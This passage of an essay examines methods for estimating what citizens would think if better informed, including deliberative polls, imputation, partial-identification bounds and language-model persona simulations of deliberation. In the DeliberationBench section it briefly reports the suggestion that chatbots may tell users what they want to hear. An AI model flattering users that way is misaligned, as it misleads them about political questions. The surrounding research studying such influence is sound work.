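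The methods also estimate different things, so even if their results are broadly similar, they can differ without either being wrong. Imputation estimates what Ruth would think if she had the knowledge of someone who has followed politics for years. The poll estimates what she would think after spending a weekend on this topic with the other participants. Suppose imputation puts informed support for the drug at 60% and a deliberative poll puts it at 45%. The poll's participants may have learned the survival figure, which even people with perfect civics scores usually don't know. Or they may have lacked the background to see why an argument was misleading. We would have to find out which happened before choosing between the numbers, and even then the choice would depend on which of Ruth's two hypothetical opinions we wanted to know.

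### Opinions that fade

By July 2020, most of the change in participants' opinions on immigration, foreign policy and the economy had disappeared, while their shift on health care had hardly faded. But when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with people who had not taken part, there appeared to be no lasting effect on policy opinions.

They argue that this doesn't matter if the purpose is to consult the public. People forget what they learned, go back to their usual friends and media, and hear new and perhaps one-sided claims. A government that wants the public's considered judgment should therefore ask while people still remember the arguments.

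The argument works if people returned to their old views because they forgot what they had learned. If Ruth opposes the drug on Sunday but supports it again in July because she has gone back to believing that it adds years, Sunday's answer is the better guide. But she may remember the figure and have decided, away from eleven people who opposed the drug, that ten weeks is worth the money. July's answer would then be more likely to be her reflective verdict. Researchers could help to separate these cases by testing at the follow-up whether people remember the briefing and checking whether those who do also revert.

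Not all changes fade so quickly. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* describes a six-day event on energy and climate, after which opinion had changed in two of five policy areas. Both changes were still there six months later. The event was longer than the weekend in Dallas and covered fewer topics, which may have helped the changes last, though a single case can't show this. For many events, nobody knows whether the changes lasted. In Stanford Woods Institute's *Q&A America in One Room*, the organizers of a later America in One Room, on climate and energy, say they did not follow up on whether opinions lasted.

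The Dallas weekend had one lasting effect on participants, who a year later differed significantly from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. A modeler who waits for the "settled" view may therefore be measuring people the event made more interested in politics, as well as better informed about five issues.

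### Deliberative polls as a standard for chatbots

More and more people discuss politics with chatbots, which can change their minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging this influence by whether it resembles the effect of a deliberative poll. One advantage is that people who disagree about taxes might still agree that a balanced discussion is a fair way to change someone's mind.

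Researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Then 4,088 people rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, talked to one of six chatbots widely used in 2025, and rated the proposals again. Most discussed their topic for about ten minutes on average, but a randomly chosen quarter talked about travel instead. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with a chatbot. Conversations about travel produced no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain the result.

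Deliberation had brought people's opinions closer together, while opinions after the chatbot conversations were slightly further apart, though the increase was not significantly larger than among people who talked about travel. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on the 10-point scale in the deliberative polls, but it didn't shrink after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, though their data don't confirm this.

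Two processes can have the same effect on the average and very different effects on individuals. Suppose two people start at 2 and 8. Deliberation moves them to 4 and 8, and a chatbot moves them to 2 and 10. The average rises from 5 to 6 both times, but the gap between the two people narrows from 6 to 4 with deliberation and widens to 8 with the chatbot.

The standard also depends on every choice the polls' organizers made. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must select the briefing material and that nobody can do this neutrally. They also note that a chatbot might inform people better than the poll did, in which case a difference from the poll's results would count in the chatbot's favor. The benchmark uses opinions from the end of each event. Nine of its proposals, on taxes and benefits, come from the Dallas weekend, where most of the average shift on economic questions had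 disappeared ten months later.

Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train chatbots to match the polls. This is wise, because a chatbot could learn to push people toward the right averages without giving them good reasons. The benchmark seems useful as a warning signal, because if a chatbot moved millions of people in the opposite direction from how a balanced discussion moves them, someone should find out why.

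### From the sample to everyone else

The last step is to apply the result to people who didn't take part. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?* (2021) explains that researchers usually interpret the final survey in a deliberative poll as a sample of what the whole public would think if everyone had received the same extensive briefing.

This method works best if people who attend would react like those who don't. Suppose 30 of every 100 people invited to discuss the drug accept, and support among them falls by 10 points. If the other 70 would have reacted the same way, the public's informed support is 10 points lower than its reported support. If the other 70 would not have changed their minds, it is only 3 points lower. Matching the sample to the public on age, income and party helps, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing drug funding may be unusually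 open to argument.

Boudreau and colleagues offer some evidence about people who would rather not be informed. They let one group choose whether to receive information about the candidates, and 50.8% accepted. Accepting raised the chance of picking the closer candidate by an estimated 9 points. If only people who would accept benefited, giving everyone the table of positions should have raised the average chance by about 4.6 points, but it rose by 7.6. So the people who declined would probably have benefited too, though the groups are too small to be sure. But even the people who declined had agreed to take a survey, which only about 1.5% of those invited completed.

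A modeler can learn more about Ruth from an experiment than from imputation, because an experiment measures the same people's views before and after they are informed. Suppose 40 people with her background initially support the drug, as she does, and 28 of them still support it after the briefing. Her chance of remaining a supporter is then about 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. This prediction uses her own initial answer, whereas imputation gave the same prediction for her and her neighbor who opposes the drug. But it still treats her like everyone else with her background who gave that answer, and nobody has asked her what she makes of the ten weeks.

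Ahlstrom-Vij discusses a proposal by the philosopher Claudio López-Guerra in which a lottery would pick a random group of citizens, and only those who completed a program of learning and discussion could vote. Their votes would express conclusions they had reached themselves, so the method would not require predicting what absent people would think. If Ruth lost the lottery, she would have no vote, and it would again take inference to tell whether the result matched what she would have concluded.

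No experiment can inform people of something that nobody knows. If the drug were new and no trial had measured survival, participants could learn only that from a briefing and would have to guess the rest. The modeler could ask for conditional answers, such as whether Ruth would pay for six extra months or for ten weeks, and use the one that matched the results when they came in. This works only if the modeler knows which facts will matter. One of the polls in DeliberationBench asked 393 Americans in 2023 how human-like chatbots should be. ChatGPT was less than two years old, so nobody could tell them what it is like to grow up with a chatbot.

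## Simulating deliberation with language models

A deliberative poll needs hundreds of people and a free weekend. A language model can produce hundreds of imitation participants in an afternoon, so a modeler who wants to know what people like Ruth would conclude about the cancer drug could run the whole poll on a computer. The procedure copies a real one:

1. Create a persona agent for each participant by putting a profile from census or survey records into the model's prompt.
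2. Ask each agent the policy question and record its first answer.
3. Add a briefing to the prompt, or put several agents in a "room" where each adds statements to a shared transcript.
4. Ask the question again and count the final answers.

An agent's "opinion" is just the option the model outputs when the prompt asks it to choose. If $M$ is the language model, the final answer is

$$\hat y = M(\text{profile},\ \text{briefing},\ \text{transcript},\ \text{instructions})$$

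In a simulation, only the profile comes from Ruth. It might list her age, region, job and party, but not how much ten more weeks of life matter to her or how she reacts when a widower disagrees with her. Imputation fills that gap with data from better-informed people, and in a deliberative poll Ruth fills it herself. In a simulation, the model's training fills it, with patterns from text written by and about people like her and whatever the developer trained into the model afterward. The result also depends on the modeler's instructions, such as whether an agent may answer "undecided". It is harder to see which traits push the prediction in which direction with a language model than with a regression.

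### Korean personas and Korean citizens

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested each stage of this procedure on six models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-6-luna, GPT-6-sol, Qwen-3.8-flash, Claude-Haiku-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1. They started with 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. These simulated citizens chose between two positions on eight policy questions from national surveys, so their answers could be compared with those of real citizens.

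GPT-6-sol's agents were off by an average of 31 percentage points per question. Nearly all of them preferred promoting flexible work for parents over raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of people. Only 11% preferred tax benefits over cash support for families, compared with 56% of people. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points.

The agents were also more alike than real people. The original environmental survey asked people to pick their top two options from a list. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4–8% of the time, whereas two GPT-6-sol agents with the same traits did so 46–47% of the time. The agents also failed to show which groups favored a policy more. In 110 comparisons between groups, they got the direction right in 49 and wrong in 51, and the other 10 were ties.

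Without any profile, the model's average error was 41 points. Giving it four demographic facts reduced the error to 30, and adding the life story made no further difference. This suggests that a richer description of Ruth may not produce a better imitation of her, although these life stories were invented and a real one might contain more useful information.

### Debates in which nobody hears anyone else

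An agent whose initial answer is wrong could still change it for the right reasons. Jang and colleagues therefore put agents in groups of six, three on each side of a policy question, for three rounds of debate. In each round, every agent spoke once after reading the transcript. After each round, every agent privately answered the policy question again.

The transcripts look like deliberation. Agents respond to each other's points more often as the debate goes on, and most end up giving reasons for both sides. Between 35% and 50% of agents change their position, and on six of seven questions an even split becomes a clear majority.

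The researchers then ran the same rooms as *sealed monologues*, in which each agent could see only its own earlier statements. The results were nearly the same as after debate. On whether to put the environment ahead of economic growth, an average of 5.7 of the six GPT-6-sol agents favored the environment in both conditions. For five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues across all questions was less than half an agent per room.

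Hearing others had some effect. It was largest on whether to rely on penalties or voluntary efforts to protect the environment, the one question that had divided GPT-6-sol's agents fairly evenly. On average, 2.5 agents favored penalties after debates and about 2 after monologues. But a modeler who saw only the debates would naturally have credited the arguments with changes that mostly happened without them.

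People can also talk themselves into a new view, and an ordinary deliberative poll doesn't separate that from the effect of discussion. The agents seem less human in how easily the prompt can stop them from changing their views. When Jang and colleagues added one line to the first-round prompt, restating the agent's own survey answer, the share that changed sides fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 15% or less for the other models. Both versions of the prompt seem reasonable, so a modeler could report either that deliberation changes almost half of all minds or that it changes hardly any.

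### The Shin-Kori reactors

These debates had no human counterpart, so Jang and colleagues also simulated a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Surveys recorded the panel's opinions at the start, after members had received presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Among those who chose a side, support for resuming construction went from 57.0% to 59.3% to 59.2%.

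But the share of undecided members fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Among all members, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Most of the change came from undecided members making up their minds, and they split in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided.

For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from real first-wave survey records, using each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage favoring resumption among those who chose a side.

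| | At the start | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Real panel** | **57.0** | **59.3** | **59.2** | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

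All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the panel decided. Information moved the panel slightly toward resuming but moved five of the six models the other way. Debates and sealed monologues again gave similar results, at most 9 points apart.

The models correctly identified which of two groups, such as supporters of different parties, was more supportive in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where the groups initially differed by more than 5 points in the real survey. They did much better than the fictional Koreans, perhaps because the records included party. But their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

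When the researchers asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. To check whether having this information was distorting the simulation, the researchers reran it with a made-up name for the plant. No model's results came more than 2 points closer to the panel's, and three models' results moved further away.

Giving the agents their respondents' real first answers brought the final results closer to the panel's, with 43% to 54% in favor of resuming. But this was mostly because agents took whichever side the prompt gave them. When an agent's answer after the summaries differed from the side it was told to support, the agent ended on the assigned side at least 88% of the time.

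The researchers also showed agents a statement arguing against their current position and varied only who had supposedly made it. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% switched sides when the statement was labeled as their own previous turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's, and 18% when it was labeled as another participant's. All six models switched most often when the statement was labeled as their own, and less often when it was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label.

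Nobody ran this test on the real panel, and people might also trust experts more than strangers. But a simulated debate consists entirely of statements from other participants, which these agents tend to discount. That may help explain why debates and monologues ended so similarly.

The simulation was much simpler than the real event. Each summary was only about 340 Korean characters long, and the agents had no expert presentations or moderators. A more detailed simulation might do better. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and several of the six are smaller, cheaper models.

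### Hostility toward the other party

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, ran a similar test using America in One Room, the deliberative poll held in Dallas. They built 526 personas from participants' profiles, each with 13 attributes such as party, age, income and state. Each model answered the poll's questions twice, first without a briefing and then with one, and had no access to its first answers the second time.

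Their main results concern five questions about people in the other party, such as whether "those people" know enough or think clearly. Answers ran from 0 to 10, and the table shows how much hostility changed.

| | Change in hostility |
| --- | --- |
| **Real participants** | **−0.21** |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

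Participants became slightly less hostile, but GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. The Gemini, Claude and Llama personas became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the participants did, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. A government that relied on GPT-5.1 might cancel its citizens' assembly for fear of making people angrier. If it relied on Gemini instead, it would greatly overestimate how much the assembly would reduce hostility.

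Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop among people who had spent a weekend discussing politics. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's increase in hostility. The result also suggests that the briefing's arguments don't explain all of the change, since adding almost any text to the prompt may shift the answers. Measured against the irrelevant articles, the political briefing lowered hostility among Gemini's personas by about 0.6 points, or three times the human change instead of six and a half times.

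The researchers attribute this to the models following a stereotype of the persona rather than reasoning from the briefing. This explanation fits the results of a further test in which the questions named the party. GPT-5.1's personas became more critical of the other party and less critical of their own, while Gemini's did the reverse. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from answers alone how the models produced them.

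The comparison with people is also imperfect because participants in Dallas questioned experts and spent a weekend with their opponents, while the personas mostly read. Perhaps reading a briefing without any discussion would have made people more hostile too, and meeting each other calmed them down. When the researchers added responses from other personas, GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on only one of the five questions, down from four. But Gemini's shift grew to 18 times the human shift, so adding discussion doesn't reliably fix the problem.

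### The same people under different settings

Anyone building persona agents must choose a model, a prompt, how much to say about each person, and a *temperature*, which controls how random the output is. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter.

Cummins reanalyzed a well-known 2023 demonstration by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, using data from 500 respondents to a 2016 American election survey. A language model predicted one of a person's answers from some of the others. Cummins compared how strongly pairs of answers, such as ideology and vote, were associated in the real data and in the data with predicted answers. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of associations would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

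Across 66 configurations of GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3, the correlation ranged from .23 to .84. The best configuration used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models. Thirteen configurations produced no usable result, mostly because the model refused to guess someone's age, gender or race. Cummins calculated a correlation of .72 for the original demonstration's simulated answers. A researcher could therefore have made the method look considerably better or worse without doing anything obviously wrong.

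The other study used 252 configurations to simulate 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. The real correlation between the scales was .26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −.40 to .78. Because the sample was small, even real data predicted the correlation only slightly better than the simulations did. When Cummins used half of the real people to predict the correlation in the other half, the typical error was .24, compared with .26 for the simulations.

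A modeler with enough human data can use it to look for a configuration that works. In the election study, Cummins picked the configuration that did best on half of the respondents. It scored .88 on that half and .80 on the other. In the smaller study, the chosen configuration was almost perfect on the first half and badly wrong on the second. Both studies concern survey answers, so the results may not carry over to debates. To choose a configuration this way for predicting Ruth's reflective verdict, the modeler would need data from people who had already deliberated about the drug.

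### Where simulation works better

Models have done much better at predicting the results of survey experiments, in which researchers show people different messages and compare their answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans reading each version of the materials. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85 across 476 effects from 70 experiments, at least as high as for human forecasters.

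The version published in *Nature* in 2026 covers nearly the same set of experiments. GPT-4's predictions were accurate even for experiments whose results weren't public when it was trained, which answers the objection that it might have seen the results during training. In a separate set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of expert forecasters.

This matters for reflective verdicts because telling Ruth that the drug adds about ten weeks is an experiment of this kind. A simulation can also be useful even if its agents start with the wrong opinions. If their support for the drug is 20 points too high both before and after they hear the figure, the error cancels out when we calculate the change in support.

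But a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages really lower support by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 overestimated effects. A modeler could scale the predictions down using past experiments, but would still need to get the size about right to know whether support for the drug would stay above 50%. We also can't learn much from one message about a weekend of competing arguments, where the Shin-Kori agents moved in the wrong direction.

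Better information about each person can help too. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier project that built agents from long interviews with more than 1,000 people. On a general survey of social attitudes, the agents matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own when asked again. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would match 68%. An interview could record that Ruth's sister died of cancer, which a list of demographics would not include. But the test measured how well the agents predicted people's current answers, not the answers people would give after learning more.

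Researchers can also train a model on human responses. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the model hadn't seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better after this training. The same approach might work for deliberation, although there have been far fewer deliberative polls to train on.

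Making the model play individuals may even be a mistake. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, asked GPT-4o-mini what percentage of a group would give each answer to 84 policy questions. Its estimates were closer to the real distribution than repeated role-playing in 77% of cases, and they largely avoided the problem of agents being too alike. A modeler could similarly ask for a direct forecast of opinion after a deliberative poll. This can't be tested on the Shin-Kori poll, because its outcome is already in the models' training data, but it could be tested on future polls.

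More recent tests of simulated survey respondents are less encouraging. The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI copies of survey respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, such as people with less education or lower incomes.

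The favorable and unfavorable results are compatible, because models can be good at predicting which of several messages will change Americans' opinions most and still be bad at predicting what a particular group thinks now or will think after a debate.

### What better models could fix

Many of these failures may disappear. A model could in principle give varied answers, ignore an article about pasta and respond to other agents' arguments. Wali and Tayyab tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers could train newer ones on records of real deliberation. Improvement isn't automatic, since Cummins found no advantage for newer models and Ratto found large errors in leading ones, but it would be rash to assume that models won't improve.

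We would still need a correct answer to check a better model against. Only a comparison with a real panel's deliberation showed that the Shin-Kori simulations had failed. Suppose two future models both reproduce twenty past polls to within 2 points, but one predicts that 60% of people would support the cancer drug after deliberating and the other predicts 45%. Their records give no reason to prefer either prediction. A real poll on the drug would show which was closer, but it would also make the simulation unnecessary.

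A government with many decisions to make could simulate deliberation on 200 questions, hold real polls on ten of them chosen at random, and use those ten to estimate how large the simulator's errors usually are. That seems a sensible way to use a good simulator, though it wouldn't show which of the other 190 predictions were wrong.

But this works only for kinds of reflection that people can go through. No group has studied the health budget for ten years and also lived through every illness it covers. A model will predict what such a group would conclude as readily as it predicts the result of a weekend deliberative poll, but nobody could check the prediction.

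### Agents that find arguments

Jang and colleagues conclude that persona agents shouldn't stand in for the public in policy decisions, but they still defend using them to find arguments. Over three rounds of debate, the average number of distinct reasons per GPT-6-sol agent rose from 2.3 to 4.1, and 76% of agents gave reasons for both sides. Someone preparing a briefing on the cancer drug could use such debates to look for considerations the organizers missed, such as what ten more weeks mean for a patient's children.

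Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, describes a system whose agents debate a policy from the viewpoints of different groups. The system reports who would be affected and the reasons behind each position. If the agents still disagree at the end, it presents the disagreement to policymakers instead of forcing a consensus.

Agents could also argue on behalf of people who have told them what they want. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which 746 people took part. Participants preferred having such agents to giving their input to a single AI model, though most would rather have taken part in the discussion themselves. Agents recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between using a single model and taking part directly. This is encouraging, but satisfaction doesn't show that an agent reached the conclusion its owner would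 have reached. Agents also had more influence when their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative, so Ruth's views might count for less if she told her agent to be brief and polite. Prabhu recommends using agents to amplify people's input rather than replace it.

Using agents to find arguments is less risky than using them to predict verdicts, because people can judge the arguments themselves. If an agent produces a bad argument about the drug, Ruth can reject it. But she can't easily notice an argument that is missing. Agents that give nearly identical answers may also overlook the same things, and a simulated widower may not raise the points a real one would. Jang and colleagues had data on people's opinions but not on their arguments, so they couldn't test whether the agents' reasons reflect those real groups would give.

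## Measuring how far the assumptions decide the verdict

Every method of predicting Ruth's reflective verdict combines data with assumptions, and a single predicted figure doesn't show how much each contributed. A modeler can find out by starting with no assumptions about what uninformed people would conclude, adding them one at a time, and seeing how the prediction changes.

Suppose a survey finds that 30% of people are informed about the cancer drug, and that 60% of these want the health service to pay for it. Informed supporters then make up 18% of the public. Nobody has observed what the other 70% would think if they were informed, so support in a fully informed public could be anywhere from 18%, if none of them would want this, to 88%, if all of them would.

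The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give a general formula for missing data of this kind. Let $p$ be the share of people who are informed, $s$ the support among them, and $u$ the support there would be among everyone else once informed. Informed support in the whole public is

$$ps+(1-p)\,u$$

The survey measures $p$ and $s$ but not $u$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the range is as wide as the uninformed share of the public, here 70 points. A bigger survey would hardly help, because with 1,000 respondents sampling error adds only about 2 points at each end, and even an infinite sample would leave the 70 points in place. Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI systems trained in the current way will deal with missing data any better than people do. They are right about this range, because 18% and 88% are both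 consistent with the survey.

### Narrowing the range

To get a narrower range, the modeler has to assume something about the other 70%. Suppose that 40% of them support the drug now.

| Assumption about the uninformed | Their support once informed | Support in the whole public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0–100% | 18–88% |
| They would differ from informed people by at most 15 points | 45–75% | 49.5–70.5% |
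| Learning would move them toward informed people's view, but not past it | 40–60% | 46–60% |
| They would judge just as informed people do | 60% | 60% |

Only the last assumption gives a single number. Statisticians call it "missing at random", and imputation makes the same assumption within each group of similar people. Dominitz and Manski accept it when chance determines which data are missing, as in an ideal randomized experiment, but political knowledge is not randomly assigned.

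The 15-point limit is easier to believe, though the modeler still has to defend the number. Dominitz and Manski describe a similar limit for American election polls, where often fewer than 2% of the people contacted respond. A pollster can assume that nonrespondents differ from respondents by no more than a certain amount. Election results later give some idea of whether that amount was reasonable, but no similar result will show what uninformed people would have thought about the drug on reflection.

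It may be more useful to ask how large a difference would reverse the majority. If everyone were informed, overall support would fall below 50% if fewer than 45.7% of the currently uninformed would support the drug, which is 14.3 points below the figure for people already informed. People who disagree about the model can then argue about whether a difference of 14 points is likely, which is a much more definite question than whether the model is good.

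Controlling for background doesn't narrow the range by itself. In the earlier example with two groups, 40% of the public was informed and 55% of informed people supported the drug, so informed support lies between 22% and 82%. We get the same range if we work it out for each group separately and combine the results. Knowing Ruth's age and religion helps only if we also assume that she would judge like informed people of her age and religion.

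Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting from weak assumptions that most people can accept and then checking what stronger ones add. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which he calls the "law of decreasing credibility". Many researchers dislike this approach because the ranges can be very wide. The statistician William Cochran helped to suggest a similar approach to missing survey data in 1954, but later thought the resulting figures too large to be useful. A range of 18% to 88% is too wide for running a health service, but it shows that someone who reports 60% from this survey got most of that precision from an assumption.

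### People whose choices depend on the framing

The same reasoning applies when people's answers depend on how someone presents the question. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. 40% of customers allow it when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out.

Goldin and Reck assume that the default doesn't affect what people want, that the two groups of customers are otherwise alike, and that a default can only pull people toward itself. Under these assumptions, the 40% who opt in would share their data under either policy, and the 35% who opt out would refuse under either policy. The remaining 25% follow the default.

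If people who choose the same way under both policies want what they choose, we can work out the preferences of this consistent 75%. Let $Y_0$ be the share who allow the use of their data when they have to opt in, and $Y_1$ the share who allow it when they have to opt out. Among consistent customers, the share who prefer to allow it is

$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0+(1-Y_1)}=\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.35}\approx 53\%$$

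This works even though the company sees each customer choose only once and can't tell which customers are consistent. The preferences of the other 25% are missing data. Anywhere from none to all of them might prefer sharing, so between 40% and 65% of all customers do.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Before the change, 49.1% joined, and afterward 85.9% did. About 63% of employees were therefore consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to be enrolled. The estimate for all employees depends on assumptions about the rest.

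| Assumptions | Employees who prefer enrollment |
| --- | --- |
| Consistent employees want what they choose, but the default may push some people away from it | 35–100% |
| The default only pulls people toward itself | 49.1–85.9% |
| Also, employees who follow the default are no keener on enrollment than the others | 49.1–77.7% |
| Also, employees who follow the default have the same preferences as the others | 77.7% |
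| Also, they have the same preferences as others of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| Also, within each such group, people follow the default when they have little at stake | 69.2% |

The last four rows each add a different assumption to the second row. Some evidence supports the third row's assumption, since enrollment was more popular in groups with more consistent employees. All three single figures are clear majorities, and the ranges in the second and third rows start just below 50%. So it is fairly safe to say that about half or more of the employees preferred enrollment, but the size of the majority is much less clear.

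We can apply the same calculation to Bartels's surveys, in which roughly 22% of people said the country spent too little on "welfare" and 64% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, 58% of people would give the same answer to both questions, and about 38% of those want more spending. But this assumes that the wording is irrelevant to what people want. Someone who associates the two phrases with different programs can give different answers without being inconsistent.

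The larger problem for predicting reflective verdicts is that people can be consistently wrong. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method, which corrects only for the effect of framing, fails when people make the same mistake under every framing. If Ruth wrongly believes that the drug adds years of life, she may support it however the pollster words the question, and the method would treat her answer as what she really wants.

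### An informed referendum on Europe

Ahlstrom-Vij's model of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shows how much a real estimate can depend on the modeler's choices. He used the British Election Study's 2017 face-to-face survey of 2,194 people, of whom 902 said they had voted Remain and 893 Leave. Removing non-voters and people with missing answers gave him a sample of 1,467, of whom 49.4% had voted Remain. He dropped two of the survey's six questions about politics because they were too easy, and combined the other four into a knowledge score.

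He then estimated the informed vote by imputation, holding constant traits such as income, education, religion, region, party and union membership. He repeated this with two other sets of controls.

| Controls | Informed Remain vote | Information effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main model | 54.5% | +5.1 points |
| Main model without party and union membership | 55.7% | +6.3 points |
| Main model plus authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | +2.5 points |

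He measured authoritarian attitudes with three questions about the death penalty, tougher sentences, and young people's respect for traditional values. In a separate check, he let informed people abstain, and Remain still got 55%.

All three models predict a shift toward Remain, so the choice among these controls affects the size of the shift but not its direction. The largest shift is two and a half times the smallest.

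The range from 51.9% to 55.7% leaves out several kinds of uncertainty, such as sampling error. Judging by the statistical significance that Ahlstrom-Vij reports for knowledge in the main model, the 5.1-point effect has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. If the margin is similar in the model with authoritarian attitudes, where the estimated effect is 2.5 points, the true effect might be zero.

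The range also leaves out the possibility that informed people differ from uninformed people in ways the survey didn't measure. Matthew Levendusky's corrections for this problem often cut information effects to between a quarter and a half of their original size. Nobody has made such a correction to the referendum model, but the next table shows how much one would matter. It adds each model's effect, first in full and then reduced, to the 48.1% that Remain got in the actual referendum.

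| Controls | Full effect | Half the effect | A quarter of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main model | 53.2% | 50.7% | 49.4% |
| Without party and union membership | 54.4% | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| With authoritarian attitudes | 50.6% | 49.4% | 48.7% |

These figures are an illustration, not a finding about how an informed Britain would have voted. They assume that an effect estimated from 1,467 survey respondents applies to the whole electorate. In the main model, Remain wins with the full effect, barely wins with half, and loses with a quarter. Remain needs 1.9 more points to reach 50%, so it loses if more than about 63% of the main model's effect comes from something other than information. A reader could not tell how fragile the result is from the three original estimates alone.

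### The 2001 tax cut

In the referendum example, one modeler tried several models. In a dispute about President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cut, two sets of researchers analyzed the same survey and reached opposite conclusions.

Bartels used the 2002 American National Election Studies survey, in which about two-thirds of respondents with an opinion on the tax cut favored it. Interviewers rated how well informed each respondent seemed on a five-point scale. In a regression that controlled for party and income, better-informed people were much less favorable to the tax cut. Bartels wrote in 2005 that, if this difference showed the effect of information, the strong plurality in favor was "entirely attributable to simple ignorance".

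Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2005), in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, broke the figures down by party and ideology.

| | Support among people rated average or below | Support among people rated very high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 89% | 96% |
| Conservatives | 82% | 88% |
| Liberals and Democrats | about half | over a third |

Bartels's regression had a single coefficient for information, so it assumed that learning more would push everyone in the same direction. When Lupia and colleagues ran separate regressions, information lowered support for the tax cut among liberals and Democrats but had no significant effect among conservatives and Republicans. They argue that we should expect this when a policy involves a trade-off. If people learned that the tax cut would increase both long-term growth and short-term inequality, some would like it more and others less.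 Some very well-informed people supported a tax cut, including Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve.

This is a strong objection. In the earlier drug example, leaving out the interaction between knowledge and background changed estimated informed support by 6 points. Here, the same omission hides that almost all of the best-informed Republicans supported the tax cut.

But Lupia and colleagues go too far when they say that Bartels's conclusion requires information to lower support among all respondents. A large enough drop among Democrats alone could turn a majority against the policy. Lupia and colleagues' figures suggest that this wouldn't have happened here. If Republicans and Democrats were equal in number and all as well informed as the top group, about two-thirds would support the tax cut, much the same as the survey found. Democrats would have to outnumber Republicans by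 about three to one before support fell below half. This rough calculation leaves out independents and people who hadn't thought about the tax cut.

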